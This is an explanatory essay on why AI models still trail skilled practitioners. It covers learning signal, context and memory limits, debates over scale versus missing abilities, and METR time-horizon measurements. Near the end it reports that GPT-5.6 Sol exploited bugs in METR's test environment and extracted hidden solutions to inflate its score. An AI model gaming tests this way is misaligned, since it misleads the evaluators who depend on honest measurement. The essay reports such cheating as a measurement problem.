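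Sharpening is often enough to close the gap with practitioners. A bookkeeper's client wants one correct set of accounts, so raising a model's success rate from 1% to 95% would remove most of the gap even if the model gained no new ability. If the model lacks a component skill altogether, a better reward may not help, and the model might need demonstrations instead. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions let it solve more problems at every number of attempts they tested.

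### What the explanation predicts

If missing learning signal is the main cause, the gap between models and skilled practitioners should depend more on how hard the work is to check than on how long it takes. A model should do relatively well at translating a large program into another language when thorough tests exist, even if the job takes a programmer weeks, and relatively badly at choosing the better of two opening paragraphs, which takes an editor a minute. Length should still matter somewhat, because long tasks provide fewer successes to learn from.

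Time horizons, the usual measure of task length, are a poor test of this explanation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known figures. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's original study used only tasks that a program could score. The study therefore measured the effect of length only where checking could be automated. A newer version adds more open-ended tasks, and models do worse on those requiring judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

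Other evidence suggests that task length is not the main factor, but it doesn't always point to the difficulty of checking work. METR (2026) found similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. METR attributed this partly to poor perception, which is a different problem from missing signal. It also notes that on SWE-Lancer, a test made from paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should be a reasonable proxy for the hours involved, did not predict whether a model would succeed.

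In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows that the tasks models can manage in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. This fits the prediction, since real work is often harder to check. But real work also depends on knowledge of the company and its past decisions, which a model may not have in its context window.

A better test would be to take a task on which models trail practitioners, build a fast and accurate checker for it, and train the same model with and without the checker's rewards. If the gap closed only with the rewards, missing learning signal would be the likely cause. If the model learned to satisfy the checker but practitioners still preferred their colleagues' work, the checker might be at fault. To detect this, the experiment would need human judges who had no part in the training.

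## The explanation from short context and no lasting memory

A model with ideal training data and feedback would still begin each new job with no memory of the last one. According to this explanation, models often have the skill a job requires but lose track of the work partway through, and they don't improve with practice the way a new employee does.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, made a well-known version of the argument in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short, self-contained text tasks that ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models "5/10" at them. His bigger complaint was that they never got better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what worked for his audience, but he could pass such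 lessons on to a model only by rewording its instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, which wouldn't work however good the notes were.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with Patel, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), he now expects superintelligence by 2030 but still says that the learning abilities models lack "do in fact impair their productivity". He thinks it is wrong to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

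Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the 2025 essay that something else was usually the main obstacle. He wrote that models failed to match people at programming even when the people had only three hours for the job. This is a strong objection because people learn little on the job in three hours, but it doesn't apply to Patel's editors, who had worked with him for much longer.

### Three claims about context

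Patel's examples support three different claims, and each needs its own test. The first is that the context window is too small to hold the whole job, so a bookkeeping agent might have to drop January's invoices before it reaches December's. The second is that the model uses the window's contents poorly, and overlooks an invoice that is there among several hundred others. The third is that the model may handle the whole year well but keep nothing in its weights, so it starts the next year from scratch.

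When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. They became good after he rewrote those paragraphs and showed it the results, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. The context window had worked well, but nothing was stored in the model's weights. Patel's other example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which replaces a long session with a summary to free up space. Afterwards it would often undo an improvement that he had worked hard to find with it, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement. A larger context window would have prevented this.

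Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the opposing view that a large enough context window might make up for fixed weights. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep all six months in its window. This would work only if models used such a long window well, and so far they often use much shorter ones poorly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites tests in which web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but less than 10% when the same tasks followed a longer history, even though the information they needed was still in the window.

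Even accurate, relevant information can make a current model perform worse. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had models forecast the final error of an AI training run from the early part of its curve. Adding details of the run slightly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts but made Claude Opus 5's worse, mostly on runs that go through the same data several times. Opus 5 gave the repetition far too much weight. In one run, the error stood at 0.625 and eventually fell to 0.526. Opus 5 predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the details. This is arguably a failure of judgment more than of memory, since the model had clearly taken in the new information.

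### Small errors over many steps

Models would fail more often on long jobs even if they never lost track of earlier work. The *p*ⁿ rule for a job with *n* requirements also applies to a job with *n* steps, as long as the model never fixes a mistake.

| Success rate per step | Completes 100 steps | Completes 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
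| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long with the same 50% success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

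Current models still differ a lot in their error rates per step. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game in which one wrong answer can ruin the rest of the game because the questioner cannot detect it. In games with 16 abstracts, Claude Opus 5 gave a wrong answer in five of eight games, while five other leading models gave none in 40 games.

A low success rate on long jobs is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a memory problem. If a model loses track of earlier work, its errors should become more likely as the job goes on, so step 90 should fail more often than step 10.

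### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that the chance of failure does not change during a job. He treats an agent like a radioactive atom, with the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured by how long a person would need. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

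where *h* is the agent's half-life. Setting *t* equal to *h* gives a success rate of 50%, so the half-life is the same as the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which 2^(−*t*/*h*) = 0.8, which gives

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32*h*.

The model therefore predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

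Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR estimated 27 minutes, which makes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon 0.09. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon alone runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes. But other models also tend to fall below the predicted ratio of 0.32. The average slope of the fitted curves in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies a ratio of about 0.2.

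A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce such a mismatch even if the failure rate on each task were constant. In an invented example, an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Many of the hard tasks fail early, which lowers the 80% horizon to 28 minutes, while the easy tasks keep the overall success rate above 50% until 4 hours 46 minutes. These figures almost exactly match those for Opus 4.5. Ord had noted that differences in difficulty could have this kind of effect.

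He gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that adds a second number, *k*, to the formula:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, this is the old model. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. *k* was below 1 for every AI model, with values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The next table shows what these values imply for an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon.

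| Length of task | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On very long tasks the person does about three times as well. This could be because people are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes, or because METR's human data mixes people of different ability, which lowers *k* just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

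A falling risk of failure does not refute the explanation, even though one would expect the risk to rise if models gradually lost track of what they were doing. In the invented example, the risk seems to fall only because the hard tasks fail first, and the same effect could hide a real rise within each task. Settling the question requires a job whose steps are all equally hard.

### Carrying out a simple plan

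Sinha and colleagues built such a job by giving each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The job required no outside knowledge or planning, so a model could fail only in carrying out the steps.

Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. Without written reasoning before each answer, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so a constant error rate does not fully explain the failures.

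The researchers then rewrote the history to find out why. When they replaced a model's earlier answers with correct ones, its accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more wrong answers to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a plausible way, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a history full of mistakes. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

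Much larger models had almost no trouble with length when the history was correct, but their own earlier errors still made them less accurate. "Thinking", in which a model trained by reinforcement learning writes out its reasoning before it answers, did help. Qwen3 models in this mode were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one. The researchers also tested how many additions a thinking model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each addition carries the same risk of error, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 additions. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on this task is necessary for success on long real jobs but doesn't guarantee it.

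Later work suggests that the weakness depends heavily on what the harness keeps in the context window. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute an MD5 hash through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from call to call. With one hosting provider, it got the right answer in 21 of the 34 runs it finished (62%), or about 99.75% accuracy per step. Another 71 runs never produced an answer, although some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped. Several of the longer failed runs skipped from round 39 to round 48.

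Success collapsed when the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context window. Sinha and colleagues had suspected that removing old reasoning might help protect thinking models from their past mistakes. The two tasks differ in many ways, but together they suggest that no single rule about what to delete will suit every task.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found that a model can start making errors long before its context window is full. A small model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 400 records and numbered each one, with no numbering errors in 20 runs. When a block of irrelevant text came before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, although the model never used more than about 60% of its window. When Serval raised one of the model's earlier numbers by ten, the model did not notice and kept counting from the wrong number in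 every run.

Both experiments used models well below the frontier, but the leading models of autumn 2026 also do worse as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which one event causes the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding harness. Longer sequences may also be harder to design, so memory loss may not explain the whole decline. The difference between harnesses is stronger evidence than the decline itself, because the model's weights were the same in both.

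### Summaries, notes and subagents

Most remedies change what is in the context window rather than the model's weights. The simplest is to summarise old material as the window fills up. This frees space but requires predicting what will matter later, and the lost reason for Patel's optimisation shows how that prediction can go wrong.

Written notes avoid some of this, because the agent can record each decision and the reason for it at the time. Retrieval goes further by storing a large collection of files, searching them when a question comes up and putting the relevant passages in the context window. According to *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from August 2026, this is still how all learning on the job works, and the results are often clumsy. Its example is Claude's memory system, which can end an answer about fruit flies by explaining how the question relates to the user's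 job search.

Short, accurate reminders seem to work well. When Serval put the correct count before each message, the small model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. In another test with irrelevant text, the numbering failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. But the reminder came from a program that already had the right answer, and a real agent would have to write its own. Longer reminders don't always help. When Serval repeated all the rules before every record, the model soon began making mistakes in spotting duplicates.

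A subagent is a separate copy of the model that does one part of a job in a fresh window and returns only the result. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes a similar method, Context-Folding, in which an agent branches off to do a subtask, then replaces the branch with a short summary. *LEAD* (2026) compared shortening the context with splitting the job into isolated steps, and found that isolation accounted for most of the improvement. But isolation also prevents the model from correcting mistakes in neighbouring steps, because it cannot see them. On a puzzle about swapping checkers, strict splitting failed beyond size 11. A version that looked a few steps ahead and compared overlapping answers allowed OpenAI's o4-mini to reach size 13. This is a modest gain on a puzzle with exact rules, and a legal brief is much harder to divide into steps.

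### Changing the weights during use

None of these methods lets a model improve as the editor does, without anyone having to write down or look up what was learned. That would probably require the weights to change during use. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material damages what it learned before. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have a commercial interest in that claim because they have started a company to build agents that learn continuously.

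Greenblatt sees a more ordinary difficulty. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same. But models are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples to learn each lesson. If he is right, the lack of lasting memory is partly a problem of poor feedback, because an agent that cannot tell whether its work went well has nothing useful to store. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, also replied to Patel's essay. He expects a gradual transition in which developers train models on recent work every week, and later every day. He gave even odds that models will learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate.

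### Testing with complete information

If short context and poor memory are the main cause of a gap, the gap should close when the model has everything it needs in a form it can use. For example, a bookkeeping agent that does worse than a practitioner over a year of accounts should match her on a single week, given the same files and a page of accurate notes about the client. If it still does worse, memory is not the main problem. Memory is also not the main problem when a model does worse than a practitioner on a short task that needs little background, such as finding the error in a one-page proof.

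Splitting up the work can be a misleading test of memory, however, because whoever divides the project has already done much of the planning. Short pieces also leave fewer chances for errors to add up, so they would raise the success rate of a model with perfect memory too. A fair test would keep the pieces the same and vary only the history, giving one group of agents the full record, another good notes and a third nothing. If the agents with good notes did no better than those with nothing, the notes were not supplying what the model lacked.

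Testing whether learning on the job explains the gap would take a longer comparison. A model and a new employee could start the same job with the same documents, and independent judges could rate both in the first week and again after six months. If their ratings are equal at first and the employee's is higher later, the cause is probably what she learned in between. Patel's transcripts would make an easy trial, since his editors' past corrections could go straight into the model's context window as examples. Greenblatt thought some simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would already be enough for those tasks.

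## Whether something more basic is missing, or only scale and better tools

Developers already know, at least in part, how to remedy missing data, weak feedback and short memory. Some prominent AI researchers argue that models built by predicting text also lack an ability that no amount of data, feedback or context will add. Others think nothing basic is missing, and expect larger models, more reinforcement learning, bigger budgets and better harnesses to close the remaining gaps one by one.

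Most of this argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can. That is much harder than matching one practitioner at one job, so the critics could be right about AGI even if a language model became an excellent bookkeeper.

### Learning a new skill from little experience

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. A chess program may beat everyone after millions of practice games, but we can infer little from its wins about how fast it would learn a different game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, similarly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

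On this view, a frontier model has learned an enormous number of skills in training but is bad at putting together a new one on the spot. Evidence against the view would be a model mastering a task unlike anything in its training with no more experience than a person needs.

ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions and counts the actions each level takes. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels in one harness. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games. Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

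ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The result is also limited because it compares Astra with about 500 members of the public, not skilled puzzle-solvers, and because the count starts at the first move of the game, leaving out everything Astra learned in training. Outsiders cannot see what Astra trained on, but if it practised on thousands of similar games, its efficiency would partly reflect that practice, which Chollet's definition tries to exclude.

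Comparisons of efficiency also depend on what is measured. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while each of its test runs of Astra cost more than $17,000. Even if a model matches people on the number of actions, a critic can still point out that people use far less energy.

### Goals and consequences

Richard Sutton objected, in a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. He also says it has no goal, since predicting the next token changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal no output is better than another. When events differ from the model's prediction, its weights don't change. An infant or a squirrel, by contrast, tries things and learns from the results.

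Patel objected that developers already add reinforcement learning after pretraining, and that a model rewarded for correct answers to Olympiad problems surely has the goal of getting them right. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of a step in a proof, but an agent has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

Sutton had another reason to distrust starting from human text. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods that scale with computation overtake methods that build in human knowledge. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games without human examples and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had used them. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice. "Always" is too strong, because AlphaProof, which he and David Silver held up as a success,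 started from human proofs.

Patel answered Sutton at more length in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). According to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, he described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts a single token. He also compared human text to fossil fuels, which are finite but were not a dead end for civilisation. He expects language models to reach AGI first, then build successors that work much as Sutton wants. If Patel is right, Sutton has correctly described what today's models lack, but their successors would have it.

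By 2026 Sutton's own claim was narrower. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he said prior knowledge and new learning should be "friends", and his co-founder Khurram Javed accepted pretraining as long as the weights keep changing afterwards. Their method gives each weight its own step size, which limits how far a new example can move it, and keeps adding units with random weights so that the network can keep learning. Javed doubts that developers could apply this to an existing model and would train a new one from scratch, because the method has to learn the step sizes along with everything else.

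This version is specific enough to test. It would count against this version if a model with fixed weights and good notes became as useful in a new workplace as a person does over the same period, or if an existing language model could keep learning from a single user through ordinary training without losing what it already knew.

### Models of the world

Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that no system yet learns a model of its surroundings and then plans with it, although he suspected there might be a counterexample. Google DeepMind's MuZero is one, since it learned its own model of Atari games and planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions that the system discovers for itself. The narrower claim is harder to test because he did not say which abstractions would count.

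Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has built a research programme around this complaint. He argues that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions, plan, or model the messy physical world, according to French Tech Journal. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that he accepts they are useful, but not that they will lead to human-level intelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that they "fool us into thinking they are smart" by manipulating language.

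His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Suppose a system watches a glass fall off a table. If it predicts the video pixel by pixel, it has to guess the path of every shard. A JEPA system turns each scene into a list of numbers that should keep only what matters, and predicts the later list from the earlier one. It can then learn to predict that the glass will break without guessing where each piece lands. To plan, it can compare the predicted results of possible actions in this simplified form and pick the best action.

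LeCun has also objected, in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, that a language model does a fixed amount of computation on its input. This objection is much weaker now that models write out their reasoning and can write more for harder problems.

Astra also poses a problem for the rest of LeCun's argument. In one test, ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze game with moving guards, it wrote a route planner, a model of the patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This looks a lot like predicting consequences and planning, though in a small world with fixed rules. LeCun could fairly answer that a kitchen is much harder than a maze. If a language model with no separately trained world model controlled a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen as skillfully as a person, that would be strong evidence against his argument. But the more he relies on the messiness of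 the physical world, the less his argument explains why models trail practitioners at editing a novel or checking a proof.

### The case for scale and better tools

The case for scale rests mainly on a long series of tests that were expected to be very difficult for models, but that models then passed. They passed FrontierMath Tier 4, and ARC-AGI-3 even faster. In July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol had just scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described it as a test of a "fluid" kind of intelligence that AI struggles with. Less than two months later, Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores above 97% for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anyone who had attributed the low scores to something basic that models lacked would have to explain how three companies supplied it within a few months.

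Better tools can improve results as much as a better model can. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a second harness, which kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and its best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in this harness, well above its score at maximum effort in the first. Most of the remaining gap therefore came from what the first harness discarded, which the first score alone could not have shown. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks people may look back on Astra as the moment someone created AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

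Recent record scores are weaker evidence for scale alone than they look. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary of the first ARC test, on which the best score rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%. Years of larger training runs had barely helped, and o3 differed mainly in being trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A critic who had said in 2022 that text prediction needed a goal and a reward would have been largely right about this test. More computation did help once the new method existed. With 172 times as much, o3 scored 87.5%, roughly halving its failures.

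Progress is also uneven. Astra's overall score on Artificial Analysis's index matched GPT-5.6 Sol's, Live Science reports, but Astra did worse than Sol on customer support, reasoning across long documents, and a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Gaps may still close one after another, but a record score on one test is poor evidence that the next gap is about to close.

### Moving goalposts and targeted training

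Believers in scale often accuse critics of changing the standards that models must meet. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, helped write one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. It also criticizes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for announcing that AGI had arrived without defining it.

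The charge is fair when someone raises the standard after a model has met it and never admits that the old standard was wrong. It doesn't fit Chollet well. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he said rapid gains would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, while ARC Prize said a perfect score would not prove AGI. Both statements came before the results. When the gains arrived, he changed his forecast, and ARC Prize wrote openly about the failed prediction.

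The critics usually answer that models do well on benchmarks because developers train for them. OpenAI had trained o3 on the first ARC test's public training set. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. High scores on older tests have also carried over poorly to newer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% and 92.5% on the first two ARC tests but 7.8% on the third, although the third is interactive and has a much harsher scoring rule.

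Developers can also make a model look better by choosing which result to publish. Live Science reports that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in OpenAI's draft announcement and 99.9% in the published version. Two Stanford researchers blamed such changes on "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different conditions in search of the highest score. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's results, at different levels of reasoning effort, so OpenAI probably just picked the best of six settings. All six scores fall between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the choice hardly matters here, but it could on a noisier test.

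Targeted training can still close the gap in a single kind of work. If a developer trains a model on bookkeeping until it matches good bookkeepers on accounts it has never seen, the gap in bookkeeping has closed. Relying on targeted training becomes a problem when someone treats the result as evidence of general ability, or when the work keeps changing in ways nobody prepared for.

Sutton and Javed think most work is like that. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation, so an agent will always meet things its training left out. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies train largely in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had worked on the simulator. People find and fix the places where the simulator differs from real roads, and he wants the agent to do that itself. This is a good argument about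 cost, but it doesn't show that targeted training fails in any one profession where a company is willing to pay for it.

### Claims that could fail

Test results can't disprove either position if it is stated only in general terms. Someone who thinks models lack something basic can say that any test a model passes didn't require it, and someone who thinks scale is enough can say that a larger model would pass the tests that current models fail.

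Marcus's reaction to Astra shows how people who think something basic is missing and people who think scale is enough can both claim the same result as support. For nearly a decade he has campaigned for AI that uses symbolic models of the world, and Astra kept compact, code-like notes on the rules of each game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". A believer in scale could call the same result a defeat for him if ordinary training produced the notes and nobody built in a symbolic component. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works. The result could have settled part of the dispute only if he had said beforehand whether the symbolic part had to be built in.

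The dispute becomes testable if it is about a number. Suppose a developer keeps the method fixed and increases the training compute, *C*. A common way to describe the error rate is

error = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *A* and *b* describe how fast the error falls, and *E* is the floor that remains however much compute the developer adds. If scale is enough, *E* lies below the practitioner's error rate. If the method lacks something basic, *E* lies above it. In the following invented example, the practitioner makes errors on 5% of tasks.

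| Training compute | Error with no floor | Error with a floor of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 20% | 20% |
| 10 times | 14% | 14% |
| 100 times | 9.8% | 11% |
| 1,000 times | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 times | 4.8% | 8.8% |

The model overtakes the practitioner at 10,000 times today's compute if there is no floor, and never does if there is one. But the two cases are identical after the first tenfold increase, and after the second they differ by only 1.2 percentage points, about as much as chance alone would move a score on a test of 500 tasks. Developers rarely keep a method fixed for that long. When they change it, as OpenAI did with o3, the floor may move too, and both sides can cite the improvement as evidence for their view.

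A fair bet would therefore specify the methods allowed, such as text pretraining and reinforcement learning with weights that stay fixed during use, as well as the task, the people to compare against, the budget and the deadline. For example, someone who believes scale is enough might bet that by the end of 2028 such a model will keep a small company's books for a year with no more errors than an experienced bookkeeper, working from the same files and at no greater cost. If the model failed, that would show only that scale was insufficient at that cost and by that date. This is a weaker conclusion than the critics' claim, though still stronger than what either side can show now.

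Chollet has come fairly close to making such a bet. According to a Hacker News thread, in February 2026 he expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", or sooner if the big laboratories targeted it. Astra did so in about seven months.

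## Multi-day software and research engineering projects

Models have probably had more training and testing on software than on any other kind of work, so it is a good field for finding out whether they fail because a job is long or because of what it involves. If length is the main cause, success rates should fall steadily as jobs get longer, whatever the task. If the type of work matters more, an agent may finish a month's work of one kind but fail at an afternoon's work of another.

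### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR has people and AI models attempt the same tasks, then estimates how a model's chance of success depends on how long a task takes a person. For the paper that introduced this method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed people with relevant expertise on a range of software and reasoning tasks. Training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

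It does this by fitting a logistic curve, which assumes that every doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls with length. If *b* were zero, length would make no difference. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a *b* of 0.86, which is about average for METR's 2025 data. It completes 77% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only 48 minutes, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* includes a chart at that level because many real jobs need the extra reliability.

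METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values as of April 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

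METR's summary of the 2025 paper says that the time a task takes humans was "strongly predictive" of whether a model would succeed, and that agents seemed to have more trouble with long sequences of actions than with single steps. This is the best evidence that length matters, but the relationship is less regular than the curve suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks hardly got more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

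### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit, and the confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, which is why METR gave Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours".

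The human times are uncertain as well. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The estimated horizons also depend on which tasks are in the suite. When METR revised the suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and random noise. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 also changed, from 165 days to 131.

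*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human task times could affect METR's results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Allowing for the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the trend itself.

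Cheating can also make a model's performance hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's test environment and extracted hidden solutions. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

### The update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than those in the old suite.

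The length of task that leading models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These figures come from The Information, as cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. They are consistent with what a METR staff member predicted earlier in the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that agents would probably no longer fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026.

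Time horizons are usually quoted at 50% success, so a horizon of one working week does not mean that Astra can reliably replace a programmer for a week. One success in several tries is also a low standard. In the older suite, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counted 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

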